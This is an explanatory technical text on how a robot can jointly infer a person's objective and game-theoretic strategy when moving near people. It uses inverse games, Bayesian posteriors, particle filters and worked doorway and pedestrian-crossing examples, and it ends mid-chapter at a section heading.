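# Inferring a person's objective and strategy together in human-robot interaction

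## What the robot has to infer: the person's objective and their strategy

A robot that works or moves among people has to predict what they will do. For example, a delivery robot in a hospital corridor has to choose its next movement before it sees what a nurse coming the other way will do next. A good choice depends on the nurse's objective and the nurse's strategy for achieving it. The robot has to infer both from a few seconds of observed motion and its designers' assumptions about people.

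Inverse reinforcement learning, which took shape around 2000, is a way to work out which preferences would explain someone's behaviour. Game theory predicts what several parties will do when each one's decisions depend on the others'. Roboticists have since combined the two, so that a robot can treat a person as someone who has preferences and is also responding to the robot.

The robot has to infer both the person's objective and their strategy. The *objective* is what the person is trying to minimise, some weighted mixture of time, effort and closeness to others. The *strategy* is how they pursue it, which in an encounter means their part in a joint arrangement, such as "go first" or "yield". Suppose a robot and a person approach a doorway from opposite sides, there is room for only one of them, and the person is walking at a little over one metre per second. The person may be in no hurry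 and about to go through first, or in a hurry but already slowing down to let the robot pass. Both explanations fit the person's speed, but the robot should stop in the first case and go in the second.

People have the same trouble with robots. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of robots in transit spaces, describes one that stopped among passengers, who could not tell whether it was yielding or stuck. When they started to walk, the robot started moving too, and a mother and child had to race past it.

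### Predicting first and planning afterwards

The natural way to program the robot has two stages: forecast where the person will walk, then plan a path that keeps clear of the forecast. Peters (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Multi-Agent Interaction*, describes this "predict-then-plan" design as the usual one, often with a forecast as simple as constant velocity. Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, write it out for a robot and a pedestrian at a door:

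$$x_h^* = \arg\max_x P_h(x), \qquad x_r^* = \arg\max_x P_r(x) \ \text{ subject to } \ S_{door}(x) + S(x, x_h^*) \ge \gamma .$$

Here $P_h$ and $P_r$ are probability densities that are high for the paths the pedestrian and the robot, respectively, would like to take. $S_{door}$ and $S$ measure how safe a path is with respect to the door and the other party, respectively, and $\gamma$ is the minimum safety the robot accepts. The robot's path does not appear in the first equation, so the forecast is the path the pedestrian would take through an empty doorway, straight down the middle, and the robot swerves to avoid it. The door is wide enough for two, and a real pedestrian would probably have moved over. Sun and colleagues' example is anecdotal, with no human subjects, but the mechanism does not depend on the details of the door.

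In a crowd, the same omission can stop a robot altogether. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* describes this "freezing robot problem", in which, past a certain complexity, the planner judges every path forward unsafe and the robot halts or makes needless manoeuvres. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) relays an argument from earlier work that even perfect forecasts of each individual would not prevent freezing, because a robot that expects no cooperation still picks a highly evasive path. The problem comes from assuming that the robot's action will not influence people's actions, which *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation* (2024) identifies as the core assumption of the two-stage design. In *AToM* (2025), a robot that relied on inaccurate predictions also tended to wait at doorways, even when the person intended to wait for it.

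Once the forecast accounts for the robot's influence on the person, the forecast and the robot's plan depend on each other. Suppose the robot predicts that the person will slow down, and therefore plans to go through. If it then changes its plan and waits, the person has no reason to slow down, and the original forecast is wrong. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* that a player that changes its strategy may change the predictions it was responding to, so it has to solve for prediction and plan together.

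A robot can plan its own path and the person's in a single optimisation, as though the two were one team. Peters objects that this forces everybody to share an objective, leaving no room for nudging or blocking. An experiment in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) supports the objection. Pairs of people built towers of blocks in a workspace 3.5 metres square while a robot drove between the tables. The data cover 80 participants, half in Michigan and half in Toulouse. Each worked beside five versions of the robot that differed only in how they predicted people's motion. One version, CoHAN, plans the people's paths jointly with the robot's and relies on both sides cooperating.

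The participants often did not cooperate. Stratton and colleagues scored how much the robot and the people each did to avoid colliding head-on with each other, with positive scores for moving out of the way and negative scores for moving further into it. In Toulouse the robot scored 0.183 and the people 0.024. In Michigan the robot scored 0.032 and the people −0.041. CoHAN's predictions were off by an average of 0.95 metres in Toulouse and 1.51 metres in Michigan, where a model that assumed everybody would stand still was off by only 1.44 metres. The Michigan robot was also much smaller and easier to ignore, so the experiment doesn't show why people there gave way less.

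Across the prediction models, a smaller average error was associated with slightly lower team productivity. This is partly because the average doesn't show what kind of mistake the robot made. If the robot underestimates a person's speed, it may conclude that it has time to cross in front of them, and block their way.

### Costs, games and equilibria

The alternative is to give each party its own objective and let each respond to the other. Write $\tau^H$ for the person's trajectory over the next few seconds and $\tau^R$ for the robot's. A *cost function* assigns a number to every pair of trajectories, and a lower number is better for the agent whose cost it is. For the person it might read

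$$J^H_\theta(\tau^H, \tau^R) = \theta_1\,\text{time}(\tau^H) + \theta_2\,\text{effort}(\tau^H) + \theta_3\,\text{closeness}(\tau^H, \tau^R).$$

The weights $\theta$ distinguish a hurried person, for whom $\theta_1$ is large, from a relaxed one. The closeness term contains the robot's trajectory, so the person's best path depends on what the robot does.

The robot has a cost $J^R$ of its own. Several decision makers, each with a cost that depends on what all of them do, make up a game. The game is *general-sum* when their costs differ but need not be opposed. Chess is a game of pure opposition, since one side's gain is the other's loss. At a door both parties lose by colliding, and they disagree only about who waits. Some invented costs in seconds, the person's first and the robot's second, make this concrete:

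| | Robot goes | Robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Person goes** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Person waits** | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both go, either could cut its cost from 10 to 2 by waiting, and if both wait, either could cut it from 3 to 0 by going. The other two cells are stable. If the person goes and the robot waits, switching to waiting would raise the person's cost from 0 to 3, and switching to going would raise the robot's from 2 to 10. The same holds with the roles exchanged. Both cells are *Nash equilibria*, meaning that no agent can lower its own cost by changing only its own strategy. Game theorists call this pattern of costs Chicken, after the drivers who head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The game has a third equilibrium, in which each party goes with probability 3/11 and waits otherwise, which leaves a 7% chance that both go.

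People can move along a continuum of paths and speeds, so checking a candidate equilibrium against every alternative is generally computationally intractable. *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a weaker condition, the *local equilibrium*, in which no agent can gain by slightly changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Two people passing each other on the left in a corridor are in a local equilibrium if neither would gain by shifting a few centimetres, even if one of them would have been better off on the far side.

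Peters's lecture *Game-Theoretic Models for Multi-Agent Interaction* describes the simplest method for finding an equilibrium, using one human and one robot. The method starts with a guess at both trajectories. It holds the robot's trajectory fixed and computes the person's best trajectory, then holds that fixed and computes the robot's, and repeats. If the trajectories stop changing, each is the best response to the other, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The procedure may instead cycle forever, and Peters recommends it mainly for debugging. Faster methods solve all players' optimality conditions at once. One example in the lecture, with five players and 25 time steps, took 35 milliseconds.

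In the solution, $\tau^H$ is the prediction and $\tau^R$ is the plan. The robot carries out the first step of the plan, observes the new state, and solves a new game from there. This method, called receding-horizon planning, lets the robot correct a prediction that has started to go wrong.

### Several strategies for one objective

The table has two stable cells for a single set of costs, so the robot could know exactly what the person wants and still not know which of the two they have in mind. A different objective can rule out a strategy, but over a wide range of objectives more than one remains. For example, if the person is more hurried, so that their waiting costs are multiplied by $w$, yielding costs them $2w$, compared with 10 for a collision. "Person yields" therefore remains an equilibrium for every $w$ up to 5. Above that it disappears, because the person would rather collide than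 wait.

One reason there can be several equilibria is that agents can pass each other in different orders. Peters and Fridovich-Keil's group simulated two agents on crossing paths and ran their solver from many random starting points. They found two kinds of solution, one for each order. Whichever agent crossed first did slightly better on its own objective, so neither order was better for both. With a third agent, they found eight kinds of equilibrium. Six correspond to the possible orders of passing. In the other two, all three agents curve round each other, clockwise or anticlockwise, and every agent did best in these two.

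Both orders also occur with real people. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026), 27 pedestrians each made 20 crossings in front of a self-driving vehicle limited to 0.2 metres per second. The vehicle chose at random between fast and slow, with probabilities taken from a repeated game of Chicken. Of the recorded moments at which the two were on course to collide, the pedestrian eventually went first in 57% and the vehicle in 43%. The split is nearly even partly because the experimenters sought close contests, starting the vehicle closer after a pedestrian had won and further away after a pedestrian had lost. The percentages therefore do not estimate how often people go first elsewhere, but the results show that the same task, under the same instructions, can end either way.

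The other common source is the side on which people pass. Two pedestrians who meet head-on sometimes step the same way, correct, and step the same way again. *A Model of the Sidewalk Salsa* (Siebinga, 2024) reproduces this behaviour in simulation. Each simulated pedestrian minimises a cost for changing speed or heading, side-stepping and accelerating, and the cost has no term that favours left or right. In two of the scenarios, Siebinga changes only the pedestrians' expectations about which side the other will take, tilting them by 30% to the left or right to represent a cultural norm. The repeated side-stepping became rarer when the expectations matched and more frequent when they were opposite. Since the costs stayed the same throughout, a robot that knew them perfectly would still have had to find out which side the other pedestrian was going to take.

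### From movement back to objective

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) estimates the objective that explains observed behaviour. Given a trajectory, it looks for cost-function weights $\theta$ that would give that trajectory a low cost compared with the alternatives. This reverses ordinary planning, which starts with a cost function and finds the lowest-cost trajectory. The early formulations by Ng and Russell in 2000, and by Ziebart and colleagues in 2008, model a single decision maker in a world that does not react.

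People are not perfect optimisers, and a method that assumed they were would have no explanation for a slightly crooked walk. The usual remedy is *noisy rationality*, also known as Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose cheaper actions more often but not always:

$$p(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(-\beta J_\theta(\tau))}{\sum_{\tau'} \exp(-\beta J_\theta(\tau'))}.$$

If two options have costs 1 and 2, the person chooses the lower-cost one with probability 0.5 at $\beta = 0$, about 0.73 at $\beta = 1$ and above 0.99 at $\beta = 5$. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that $\beta$ ranges from completely random choice to perfect optimisation. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) shows that several independent sets of axioms lead to this formula. None of these sets of axioms fixes $\beta$. Doubling every cost and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities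 unchanged, so the robot cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a person cares twice as much or is half as error-prone.

The formula also treats every option as separate, which matters when people can pass on either side. If the options include nine nearly identical paths to the left of a pillar and one to the right, all equally good, the formula gives going left a probability of 0.9. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* discusses a nested variant in which similar actions take probability mostly from one another. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a person first chooses a plan by noisy rationality, with a parameter $\beta_{plan}$, and then chooses a movement that carries out the plan, with a second parameter $\beta_{traj}$. The model can therefore represent someone who chooses a plan carefully but executes it sloppily, or the reverse.

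In the doorway example, single-person IRL cannot represent yielding, so it would attribute a slow approach to a preference for walking slowly. The multi-agent counterpart is the *inverse game*, which *Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games* (2025) defines as learning the cost function of a game from behaviour. While an ordinary game solver computes an equilibrium from everyone's costs, an inverse game solver assumes that the observed movements form an equilibrium and looks for the costs under which they would. *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations* (Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2023) does this for simulated drivers, recovering preferences such as their desired speed and how much distance they like to keep.

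Many such methods return a *point estimate*, the single best-fitting $\theta$, without a measure of its uncertainty. Jain and colleagues give the example of a driver who has just entered a junction. "Going straight" may best fit the driver's motion so far, but a robot that keeps only the best fit ignores a possible left turn.

### The joint posterior

What the robot needs is a probability for every combination of objective and strategy. Let $x$ be the observed movement and let $k$ index the equilibria. Suppose that the person has an objective $\theta$, settles on one of the strategies open to someone with that objective, and then moves. The product rule of probability gives

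$$p(x, \theta, k) = p(x \mid \theta, k)\; p(k \mid \theta)\; p(\theta).$$

The left-hand side also equals $p(\theta, k \mid x)\, p(x)$. Equating the two and dividing by $p(x)$, which is the same for every pair $(\theta, k)$, yields the *joint posterior*:

$$p(\theta, k \mid x) \propto p(x \mid \theta, k)\; p(k \mid \theta)\; p(\theta).$$

The prior $p(\theta)$ is the probability of each objective before the robot has observed anything. The likelihood $p(x \mid \theta, k)$ is the probability of the observed movement given an objective and a strategy. The robot computes it by solving the game for that $\theta$ and that equilibrium, then allowing for noise. The 'remaining term, $p(k \mid \theta)$, is the probability that a person with this objective adopts this strategy. It is zero where the objective rules the strategy out, as it did for the person who would rather collide than wait. The other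 strategies need not be equally likely. Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020) hypothesise in *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play* that people choose among equilibria according to social norms and their own personalities.

Adding up the joint posterior over strategies gives the probability of each objective, which one can also write as

$$p(\theta \mid x) = \sum_k p(\theta \mid x, k)\; p(k \mid x).$$

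The right-hand side is an average of the conclusions the robot would reach under each strategy, weighted by that strategy's probability. A robot with one built-in strategy $k_0$ sets the weight of $k_0$ to 1 and all the others to 0, regardless of the data. Fixing the objective $\theta$ distorts the estimate of $k$ in the same way.

### The doorway in numbers

Let the person at the door be either hurried or relaxed, and let there be two equilibria, "person first" and "person yields". All four combinations have prior probability 1/4. Solving the game for each gives a predicted walking speed: 1.6 metres per second for a hurried person going first, 1.0 for a hurried person yielding, 1.2 for a relaxed person going first, and 0.6 for a relaxed person yielding. Actual speeds scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.2. (Gaussian noise of this kind is itself noisy rationality,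 with the squared deviation from the predicted speed as the cost and $\beta = 1/(2 \times 0.2^2) = 12.5$.)

The robot measures 1.05. Each combination fits that measurement in proportion to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(1.05 - \text{predicted speed})^2}{2 \times 0.2^2}\right).$$

For the hurried person who yields, the difference is 0.05 and the fit is 0.969. For the relaxed person who goes first, the difference is 0.15 and the fit is 0.755. The other two combinations fit badly, at 0.023 and 0.080. The priors are equal and cancel, so dividing each fit by the total of 1.826 gives its posterior probability.

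| Objective and strategy | Predicted speed, then | Posterior after 1.05 | Predicted speed, later | Posterior after 1.15 as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried, first | 1.6 | 0.01 | 1.6 | below 0.01 |
| Hurried, yields | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Relaxed, first | 1.2 | 0.41 | 1.2 | 0.78 |
| Relaxed, yields | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.4 | below 0.01 |

After one measurement, the robot has narrowed four possibilities to two and can hardly choose between them: the person is either hurried and yielding, or relaxed and going first. Taken separately, the chance that the person is hurried is 54% and the chance that they are yielding is 57%. These figures omit the most useful thing the robot has learned, which is how the two unknowns are related. If the person is hurried, they are almost certainly yielding, and if they are relaxed, they are probably going first.

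Given the same measurement, a robot designed to assume that people always go first compares only 0.023 with 0.755 and concludes with 97% confidence that the person is relaxed. A robot designed to assume that people yield compares 0.969 with 0.080 and concludes with 92% confidence that the person is hurried. The two robots reach opposite conclusions from the same speed, and most of their confidence comes from their assumptions.

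Fixing the objective has the same effect on the inferred strategy. A robot that assumes everyone is hurried is 98% sure that this person is yielding, while one that assumes everyone is relaxed is 90% sure that they are going first. This error directly affects who enters the doorway. The case of merging traffic covers what the robot should do while both readings remain possible.

A moment later the person is closer to the door. Someone yielding should have slowed further, to 0.8 if hurried and 0.4 if relaxed, while someone going first should have kept their pace. The robot measures a speed of 1.15. It multiplies each earlier fit by the new one and again divides by the total, which raises "relaxed, first" from 0.41 to about 0.78 and lowers "hurried, yields" from 0.53 to 0.22. Multiplying is valid if the person has kept the same objective and strategy throughout and the noise in the two measurements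 is independent.

The extra data makes the estimate worse for the robot that assumes people yield. It predicts that a hurried person would now walk at 0.8 and a relaxed one at 0.4. Both predictions fit poorly, but 0.4 fits much worse, so the robot's belief in "hurried" climbs from 92% to more than 99.9%, while the joint calculation puts "hurried" at 22%. The poor fit of both candidates was evidence that the person is not yielding. Dividing by the total removed that evidence, because the robot had no other strategy to assign the lost probability to.

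The second measurement settled the question only because the equilibria's predicted speeds had changed. Had they stayed the same, "relaxed, first" and "hurried, yields" would have tied at just under 50% each, because 1.15 is as close to 1.2 as 1.05 is to 1.0. The case of two firms in one market shows that some data never separate costs from strategies. The prior over strategies also matters early on. Replacing the even split with 57% for "person first", the share of contests that Soni and Fox's pedestrians won, reverses the order of the two hypotheses after the first measurement, with "relaxed, first" at 0.48 and "hurried, yields" at 0.47.

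In the first cases, which involve crossing pedestrians and people at a shared table, only the person's strategy is unknown. Then, for highway drivers, only the costs are unknown. Later cases cover situations where both are unknown and how a robot plans under that uncertainty.

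## Crossing paths with pedestrians: inferring which equilibrium people are following

Peters and colleagues designed their 2020 method for a robot that knows each person's cost function, including their goal. The robot only has to infer $k$, the equilibrium that the people are following. It estimates $k$ by solving the game from many starting points and checking which solutions match how the people move.

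The method assumes that people settle on an equilibrium among themselves, through subtle cues that a robot would struggle to detect. The robot has to work out which equilibrium they are following and play its part in it. The people therefore decide who goes first, but everybody still shares the work of avoiding collisions. Inferring the equilibrium also gives some protection against errors in the costs. If the robot's model treats people as indifferent between left and right, but local custom favours one side, the robot can still learn the custom from their movement.

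### The crossing as a game

Each agent moves like a unicycle, which can turn and change speed but cannot step sideways. Its state consists of a position $(p_x, p_y)$, a heading $\varphi$ and a speed $v$, and it controls its turning rate $\omega$ and its acceleration $a$:

$$\dot p_x = v\cos\varphi, \qquad \dot p_y = v\sin\varphi, \qquad \dot\varphi = \omega, \qquad \dot v = a .$$

The cost has four terms. Each agent wants to reach its goal by the end of a ten-second horizon, to spend little effort on turning and accelerating, to move slowly, and to keep away from the others. One way to write such a cost for agent $i$ is

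$$J_i = \theta_1 \lVert x_i(T) - x_{g,i} \rVert^2 + \int_0^T \Big[ \theta_2(\omega_i^2 + a_i^2) + \theta_3 v_i^2 + \theta_4 \sum_{j \neq i} \max(0,\, d - \lVert p_i - p_j \rVert)^2 \Big] dt ,$$

where $x_i$ is the agent's state, $x_{g,i}$ is its goal and $d$ is the distance below which closeness starts to cost something.

Only the last term involves the other agents. It penalizes the direct path whenever somebody else is on it, and an agent can avoid the penalty by passing earlier, passing later or curving to one side, which is why there are two kinds of equilibrium for two agents and eight for three.

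### Solving the game from a starting strategy

To find one equilibrium, the robot uses a solver from an earlier paper. Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, took a standard method for planning one agent's motion and extended it to several. It starts from a guess at everybody's strategy and repeats four steps:

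1. Simulate everyone's movement under the current strategies.
2. Along that trajectory, approximate the dynamics by linear equations and each agent's cost by a quadratic function.
3. Solve the simplified game exactly, working backwards from the last time step.
4. Move each strategy a small way towards that solution, then return to step 1 unless the trajectory has stopped changing.

The approximations in step 2 make step 3 fast. When costs are quadratic and dynamics are linear, each agent's best action at a given moment satisfies a linear equation that includes the other agents' actions. The solver solves these equations simultaneously, so it doesn't have to hold one agent's strategy fixed while improving another's, as it would if the agents took turns computing a best response.

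The solution is a rule for each agent:

$$u_i(t) = \hat u_i(t) - P_i(t)\,\big(x(t) - \hat x(t)\big) - \eta\,\alpha_i(t).$$

Here $\hat x$ and $\hat u_i$ are the states and controls from step 1. The matrix $P_i$ describes how agent $i$ reacts when any agent departs from the expected trajectory. For example, if the robot drifts towards a pedestrian, the predicted pedestrian responds. The vector $\alpha_i$ is the proposed change to the plan, and it shrinks to zero as the method converges.

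The number $\eta$ sets how much of the change to accept. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that the method often diverged when they accepted all of it, because the approximations hold only near the trajectory they came from. The method typically converged with a small fixed $\eta$, such as 0.01. A solver for one agent can check after each step that the cost has gone down, but in a game one agent's cost may rise while another's falls, so there is no equivalent check and no guarantee of convergence.

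A converged solution is an exact Nash equilibrium only of the simplified game. It usually resembles a local equilibrium of the original game, but the approximation drops some of the ways one agent's actions affect another's cost. Peters and colleagues therefore call these solutions "approximate" local Nash equilibria.

In a simulated hallway where three people exchange places, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that different starting strategies led the solver to different solutions. Peters and colleagues use this dependence, which would normally be a nuisance, to identify equilibria. The solver is deterministic, so a given set of starting strategies, or *seed*, always leads to the same equilibrium. The seed can therefore stand for the equilibrium, and nobody has to list options such as "the person on the left goes first".

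Their seeds give each agent a turning rate of $\beta_\omega\cos(\pi t/T)$ and an acceleration of $\beta_a\cos(\pi t/T)$, with $\beta_\omega$ and $\beta_a$ drawn uniformly at random. The cosine goes from positive to negative halfway through the horizon, so an agent turns one way and then back, tracing an S, and either speeds up and then slows down or does the reverse. The sign of $\beta_\omega$ determines which side the agent swerves to, and the sign of $\beta_a$ determines whether it reaches the middle early or late.

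### Updating the probabilities of the equilibria

The robot uses *particle filtering*. It keeps a collection of these solutions, called particles, and gives each a starting weight of 1. Every tenth of a second, the robot observes where everybody is and updates the collection.

For each particle, it solves the game again from the previous state, using that particle's last strategies as the starting point. It then predicts the current state $\hat x^{(k)}$, assuming that the people followed their part of equilibrium $k$ while the robot did what it actually did. The closer the prediction is to the observed state $x$, the more weight the particle keeps:

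$$w^{(k)} \leftarrow w^{(k)} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - \hat x^{(k)} \rVert^2}{2 \times 0.1}\right).$$

This is a Gaussian with a variance of 0.1 in every coordinate. It covers people's departures from equilibrium, errors in the costs and dynamics, and numerical error in the solver. Peters and colleagues call the choice "somewhat arbitrary". The same variance applies to coordinates measured in metres, radians and metres per second.

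The variance determines how fast the robot infers which equilibrium people are following. Suppose two people are following equilibrium A exactly, and at every step equilibrium B mispredicts each person's speed by 0.1 metres per second and heading by 0.1 radians. The squared error is 0.04, so B keeps 82% of its weight per step and falls to 5% after 1.5 seconds. If B is wrong only about one person's speed, it keeps 95% per step and takes 6 seconds to fall to 5%, which is more than half of the encounter.

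After the update, the robot merges particles whose trajectories have become nearly the same and combines their weights. Dividing each weight by the total gives the probability of each equilibrium. The robot then carries out its own part of the most probable equilibrium.

Peters and colleagues reject the simpler option of averaging the equilibria, weighted by probability, because people would not usually follow the averaged strategy. The average can be bad even when each equilibrium is good. Suppose that in one equilibrium the person reaches the crossing point after 2 seconds and the robot after 4, and that in the other the times are swapped. If the two are equally likely, the average has both arriving after 3 seconds. Averaging a pass on the left with a pass on the right likewise sends both straight down the middle.

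Following the most probable equilibrium avoids this, but the robot then behaves the same way whether that equilibrium's probability is 51% or 99%. The authors considered weighing each possible action against all the equilibria, the approach used for merging traffic, but judged it too difficult here because there were too many combinations to evaluate.

### Results in simulation

Peters and colleagues first tested prediction alone. The robot observed three simulated agents crossing and forecast their positions over the next ten seconds. The comparison method picked an equilibrium at random and, like the filter, solved the game again after every observation. Over 100 simulations, both methods were accurate at the start of the forecast, because the robot had just observed the agents' positions, and at the end, because the agents' goals were known. Inferring the equilibrium significantly reduced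 the squared error in the middle of the forecast, when the agents meet.

The robot took part in the second test. It crossed paths with two simulated people 100 times with each planning method, and the people followed an equilibrium drawn at random. When the robot inferred their equilibrium, it and both people had lower costs than when it stuck to a random equilibrium of its own. With five agents, the robot benefited even more from inferring the equilibrium. Peters and colleagues attribute this to the number of equilibria, since a robot that guesses is less likely to choose a compatible equilibrium when there are more to choose from.

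Random guessing is a weak baseline, though. If the seeds fell evenly among the eight kinds of equilibrium for three agents, a random choice would match the people's about one time in eight. The tests show that choosing the right equilibrium matters a good deal when people are following one, but they do not compare the filter with simpler ways of choosing it, such as assuming that whoever is closer to the crossing point goes first.

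The run times explain why the authors tested only small groups:

| | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Particles | 50 | 150 |
| Solving one game from scratch | 50 ms | 285 ms |
| Solving it again from the last solution | just under 2 ms | 131 ms |
| Updating every particle once | about 0.1 s | 19.7 s |

With three agents, updating all 50 particles takes about as long as one time step, so the robot can just keep up. Starting up is slower, because fifty games at 50 milliseconds each take 2.5 seconds on a single processor thread. A pedestrian walks about three metres in that time.

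With five agents, the robot plans too slowly to run in real time. Planning gets faster as the robot becomes more confident, because many particles merge and others drop out, but a planning step still takes 3.2 seconds on average, 32 times the length of a time step. The particles do not depend on one another, so the work could be split across several threads.

The five-agent solver was already a faster variant, from *An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics* (2019), which uses a change of variables to make the dynamics exactly linear. According to that paper, the computation in this family of methods grows with the cubes of the number of players and the number of state variables. Each extra pedestrian adds one player and four state variables, so going from three agents to five multiplies the computation per iteration by $(5/3)^6$,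 or about 21.

### When the costs are unknown as well

*Accommodating Intention Uncertainty in General-Sum Games for Human-Robot Interaction* (2020), Peters's master's thesis at Hamburg University of Technology, drops the assumption that the robot knows people's costs. Peters's notes on the accompanying code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *GameInference.jl* (2020), describe two kinds of scenario. In one, the robot meets two simulated pedestrians without knowing where they are going, and gives equal probability to each one going straight on or turning left. In the other, it does not know how much people mind being close to others. In both, the robot has to infer people's objectives as well as their strategies.

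The extended filter follows from the joint posterior. Each particle now holds a pair $(\theta, k)$. To create particle $i$, the robot draws an objective $\theta^{(i)}$ from the prior $p(\theta)$, draws a random seed, and solves the game for that objective from that seed, which gives an equilibrium $k^{(i)}$. The update is the same as before, except that the prediction depends on both:

$$w^{(i)} \leftarrow w^{(i)}\, p\big(x \mid \hat x(\theta^{(i)}, k^{(i)})\big).$$

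The probability of any pair $(\theta, k)$ is the total weight of the particles that hold it, divided by the weight of all particles. Here, the robot should merge only particles that share an objective. Two particles with different objectives may predict nearly the same movement for now, like the hurried person who yields and the relaxed one who goes first, and merging them would lose the distinction the robot is trying to make.

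The derivation also shows that, if merging adds the weights together, the filter implicitly sets $p(k \mid \theta)$ in the joint posterior to the share of seeds from which the solver reaches $k$. That share depends on the solver and on how the designers chose the seeds, and there is no reason it should match how often people follow equilibrium $k$.

In the doorway example, the two strategies were equally likely for each objective, and after one measurement "hurried, yields" led "relaxed, first" by 0.53 to 0.41. If instead 80% of the seeds for a hurried person and 40% of those for a relaxed one happened to end in "person first", the same measurement would put "relaxed, first" ahead by 0.54 to 0.34. The robot would reach a different conclusion about the person because of how its solver searches. The designers can prevent this by merging the particles before the first observation and then setting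 the weights to probabilities they choose. The original filter, with known costs, has the same problem and the same remedy.

The larger difficulty is the number of games. Two pedestrians with two possible goals each make four combinations of objectives. If each combination allowed eight kinds of equilibrium, there would be 32 pairs of objectives and equilibrium to tell apart, and 50 particles would give fewer than two for each. Unknown weights are worse because they can take any value. Trying five values for each of three weights, with 50 seeds per combination, would mean solving 6,250 games. At 2 milliseconds per game, that would take 12.5 seconds for every tenth of a second of walking.

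Jain and colleagues criticize the thesis because its particle filter has to solve many equilibrium problems while the robot is moving. They also discuss an alternative that replaces random particles with a few carefully placed samples. This requires solving fewer games, but it can only represent a belief with a single peak. If a pedestrian will either go straight or turn left, the peak could fall between the two goals, where the person is not going.

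### Agreement, coverage and real people

The filter fits one equilibrium to everyone. If two pedestrians each expect to go first, their movements do not belong to any single equilibrium, so every particle predicts badly. Dividing the weights by their total then hides the bad fit, as it did for the robot at the door that had only one strategy to choose from. The designers could have the robot check the total before dividing and slow down when no particle fits.

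People do not always agree in advance. Siebinga's simulated pedestrians, for example, have clashing expectations. Similar failures occur between machines. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) describes a chase in which each party computes its own equilibrium. In the pursuer's equilibrium the evader turns right at the boundary, while in the evader's own equilibrium the evader turns left.

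The disagreement does not necessarily resolve itself. In *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (2025), robots that followed trajectories from different equilibria collided in most of the cases tested, and letting them replan at every step did not solve the problem. This is a good reason to infer the other party's equilibrium, but it also means that a robot using Peters and colleagues' method depends heavily on people following one.

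People may also change their minds partway through. The probability model behind the filter allows for this, since the next equilibrium can depend on the last one and on the current state. The algorithm is less flexible, because an equilibrium that has lost most of its weight recovers only after a run of evidence in its favour, and one that has dropped out of the collection cannot come back. Peters and colleagues suggest resampling, a standard way of refreshing the particles, and modelling people as more likely to switch when their current equilibrium is getting worse for them.

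The robot also cannot infer the equilibrium people are following if none of the sampled seeds leads to it. Peters and colleagues say it was easy to find suitable seeds for their experiments, but that other environments would need different ones. Even when the seeds can reach every equilibrium, a random sample may miss some. If only 2% of seeds lead to a particular equilibrium, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of missing it.

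*MultiNash-PF* (Bhatt, Askari and colleagues, 2024) measured how inefficient random starts can be. Two simulated agents swapped places around an obstacle with a radius of 4 metres. In two of the six equilibria, the agents took opposite sides of the obstacle, and in the other four they took the same side and one waited for the other. An optimiser started from random points needed an average of 18.6 runs to find all six. If each equilibrium had been equally easy to reach, the expected average would have been 14.7, so some were probably harder to find.

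Their own method uses a particle filter to generate rough versions of promising trajectories, groups similar ones, and runs the optimiser once per group. It found all six equilibria in six runs and cut the average time from 6.7 to 3.4 seconds. It applies to a narrower class of games, in which each agent's cost depends only on its own movement, and collision avoidance is a fixed constraint on everyone. In these games, any local minimum of the summed costs is a local equilibrium, but there may be others that this search does not find. The comparison also used random starts rather than the S-shaped seeds of Peters and colleagues, so the figure of 18.6 runs cannot be applied to their crossing.

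Bhatt and colleagues also tested their method with a real person, who swapped places with a small wheeled robot. The robot computed two equilibria beforehand, one in which both keep right and one in which both keep left. As the person walked, the robot compared their path with each equilibrium and committed to one only when the difference in fit passed a threshold. In the trial they illustrate, the two equilibria fitted almost equally well after 2 seconds, and the person was clearly keeping right by 4 seconds. The robot identified the side and avoided a collision in all ten trials, which is compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate of up to 26%. The experimenters had told the person which side to take, so the trials did not test whether people settle on an equilibrium by themselves.

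The simulated people in Peters and colleagues' work are even easier to read. Their movements come from the game the robot is solving, with costs the robot knows, so some particle is likely to be nearly right from the start. Real people may not do their share of the avoiding, and many participants who built towers beside Stratton and colleagues' robots did not. The 2020 paper leaves a study with human participants to future work. Peters's 2026 dissertation, which develops several later methods, still relies mainly on simulation, with selected demonstrations on a mobile ground robot. In the next case, people choose for themselves when to go first as they reach across a table they share with a robot arm.

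## Reaching across a shared table: inferring who expects to go first

Two people cooking at one counter have separate goals, but each can get in the other's way. Bansal and colleagues call this *parallel play*, a term psychologists use for young children who play beside each other without playing together. Their 2020 method is for a robot arm that shares a workspace with a person in this way. Like Peters and colleagues' robot, the arm is given the person's costs and has to infer which equilibrium the person expects. The two methods differ in how the robot finds the equilibria and in the probability it assigns to each before anyone moves.

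In the task, two simulated arms, each with two joints, move over a flat surface. Each arm must pick up its own object and carry it to its own destination. The robot's planner controls one arm, and a simulated or real person controls the other.

### From sampled plans to equilibria

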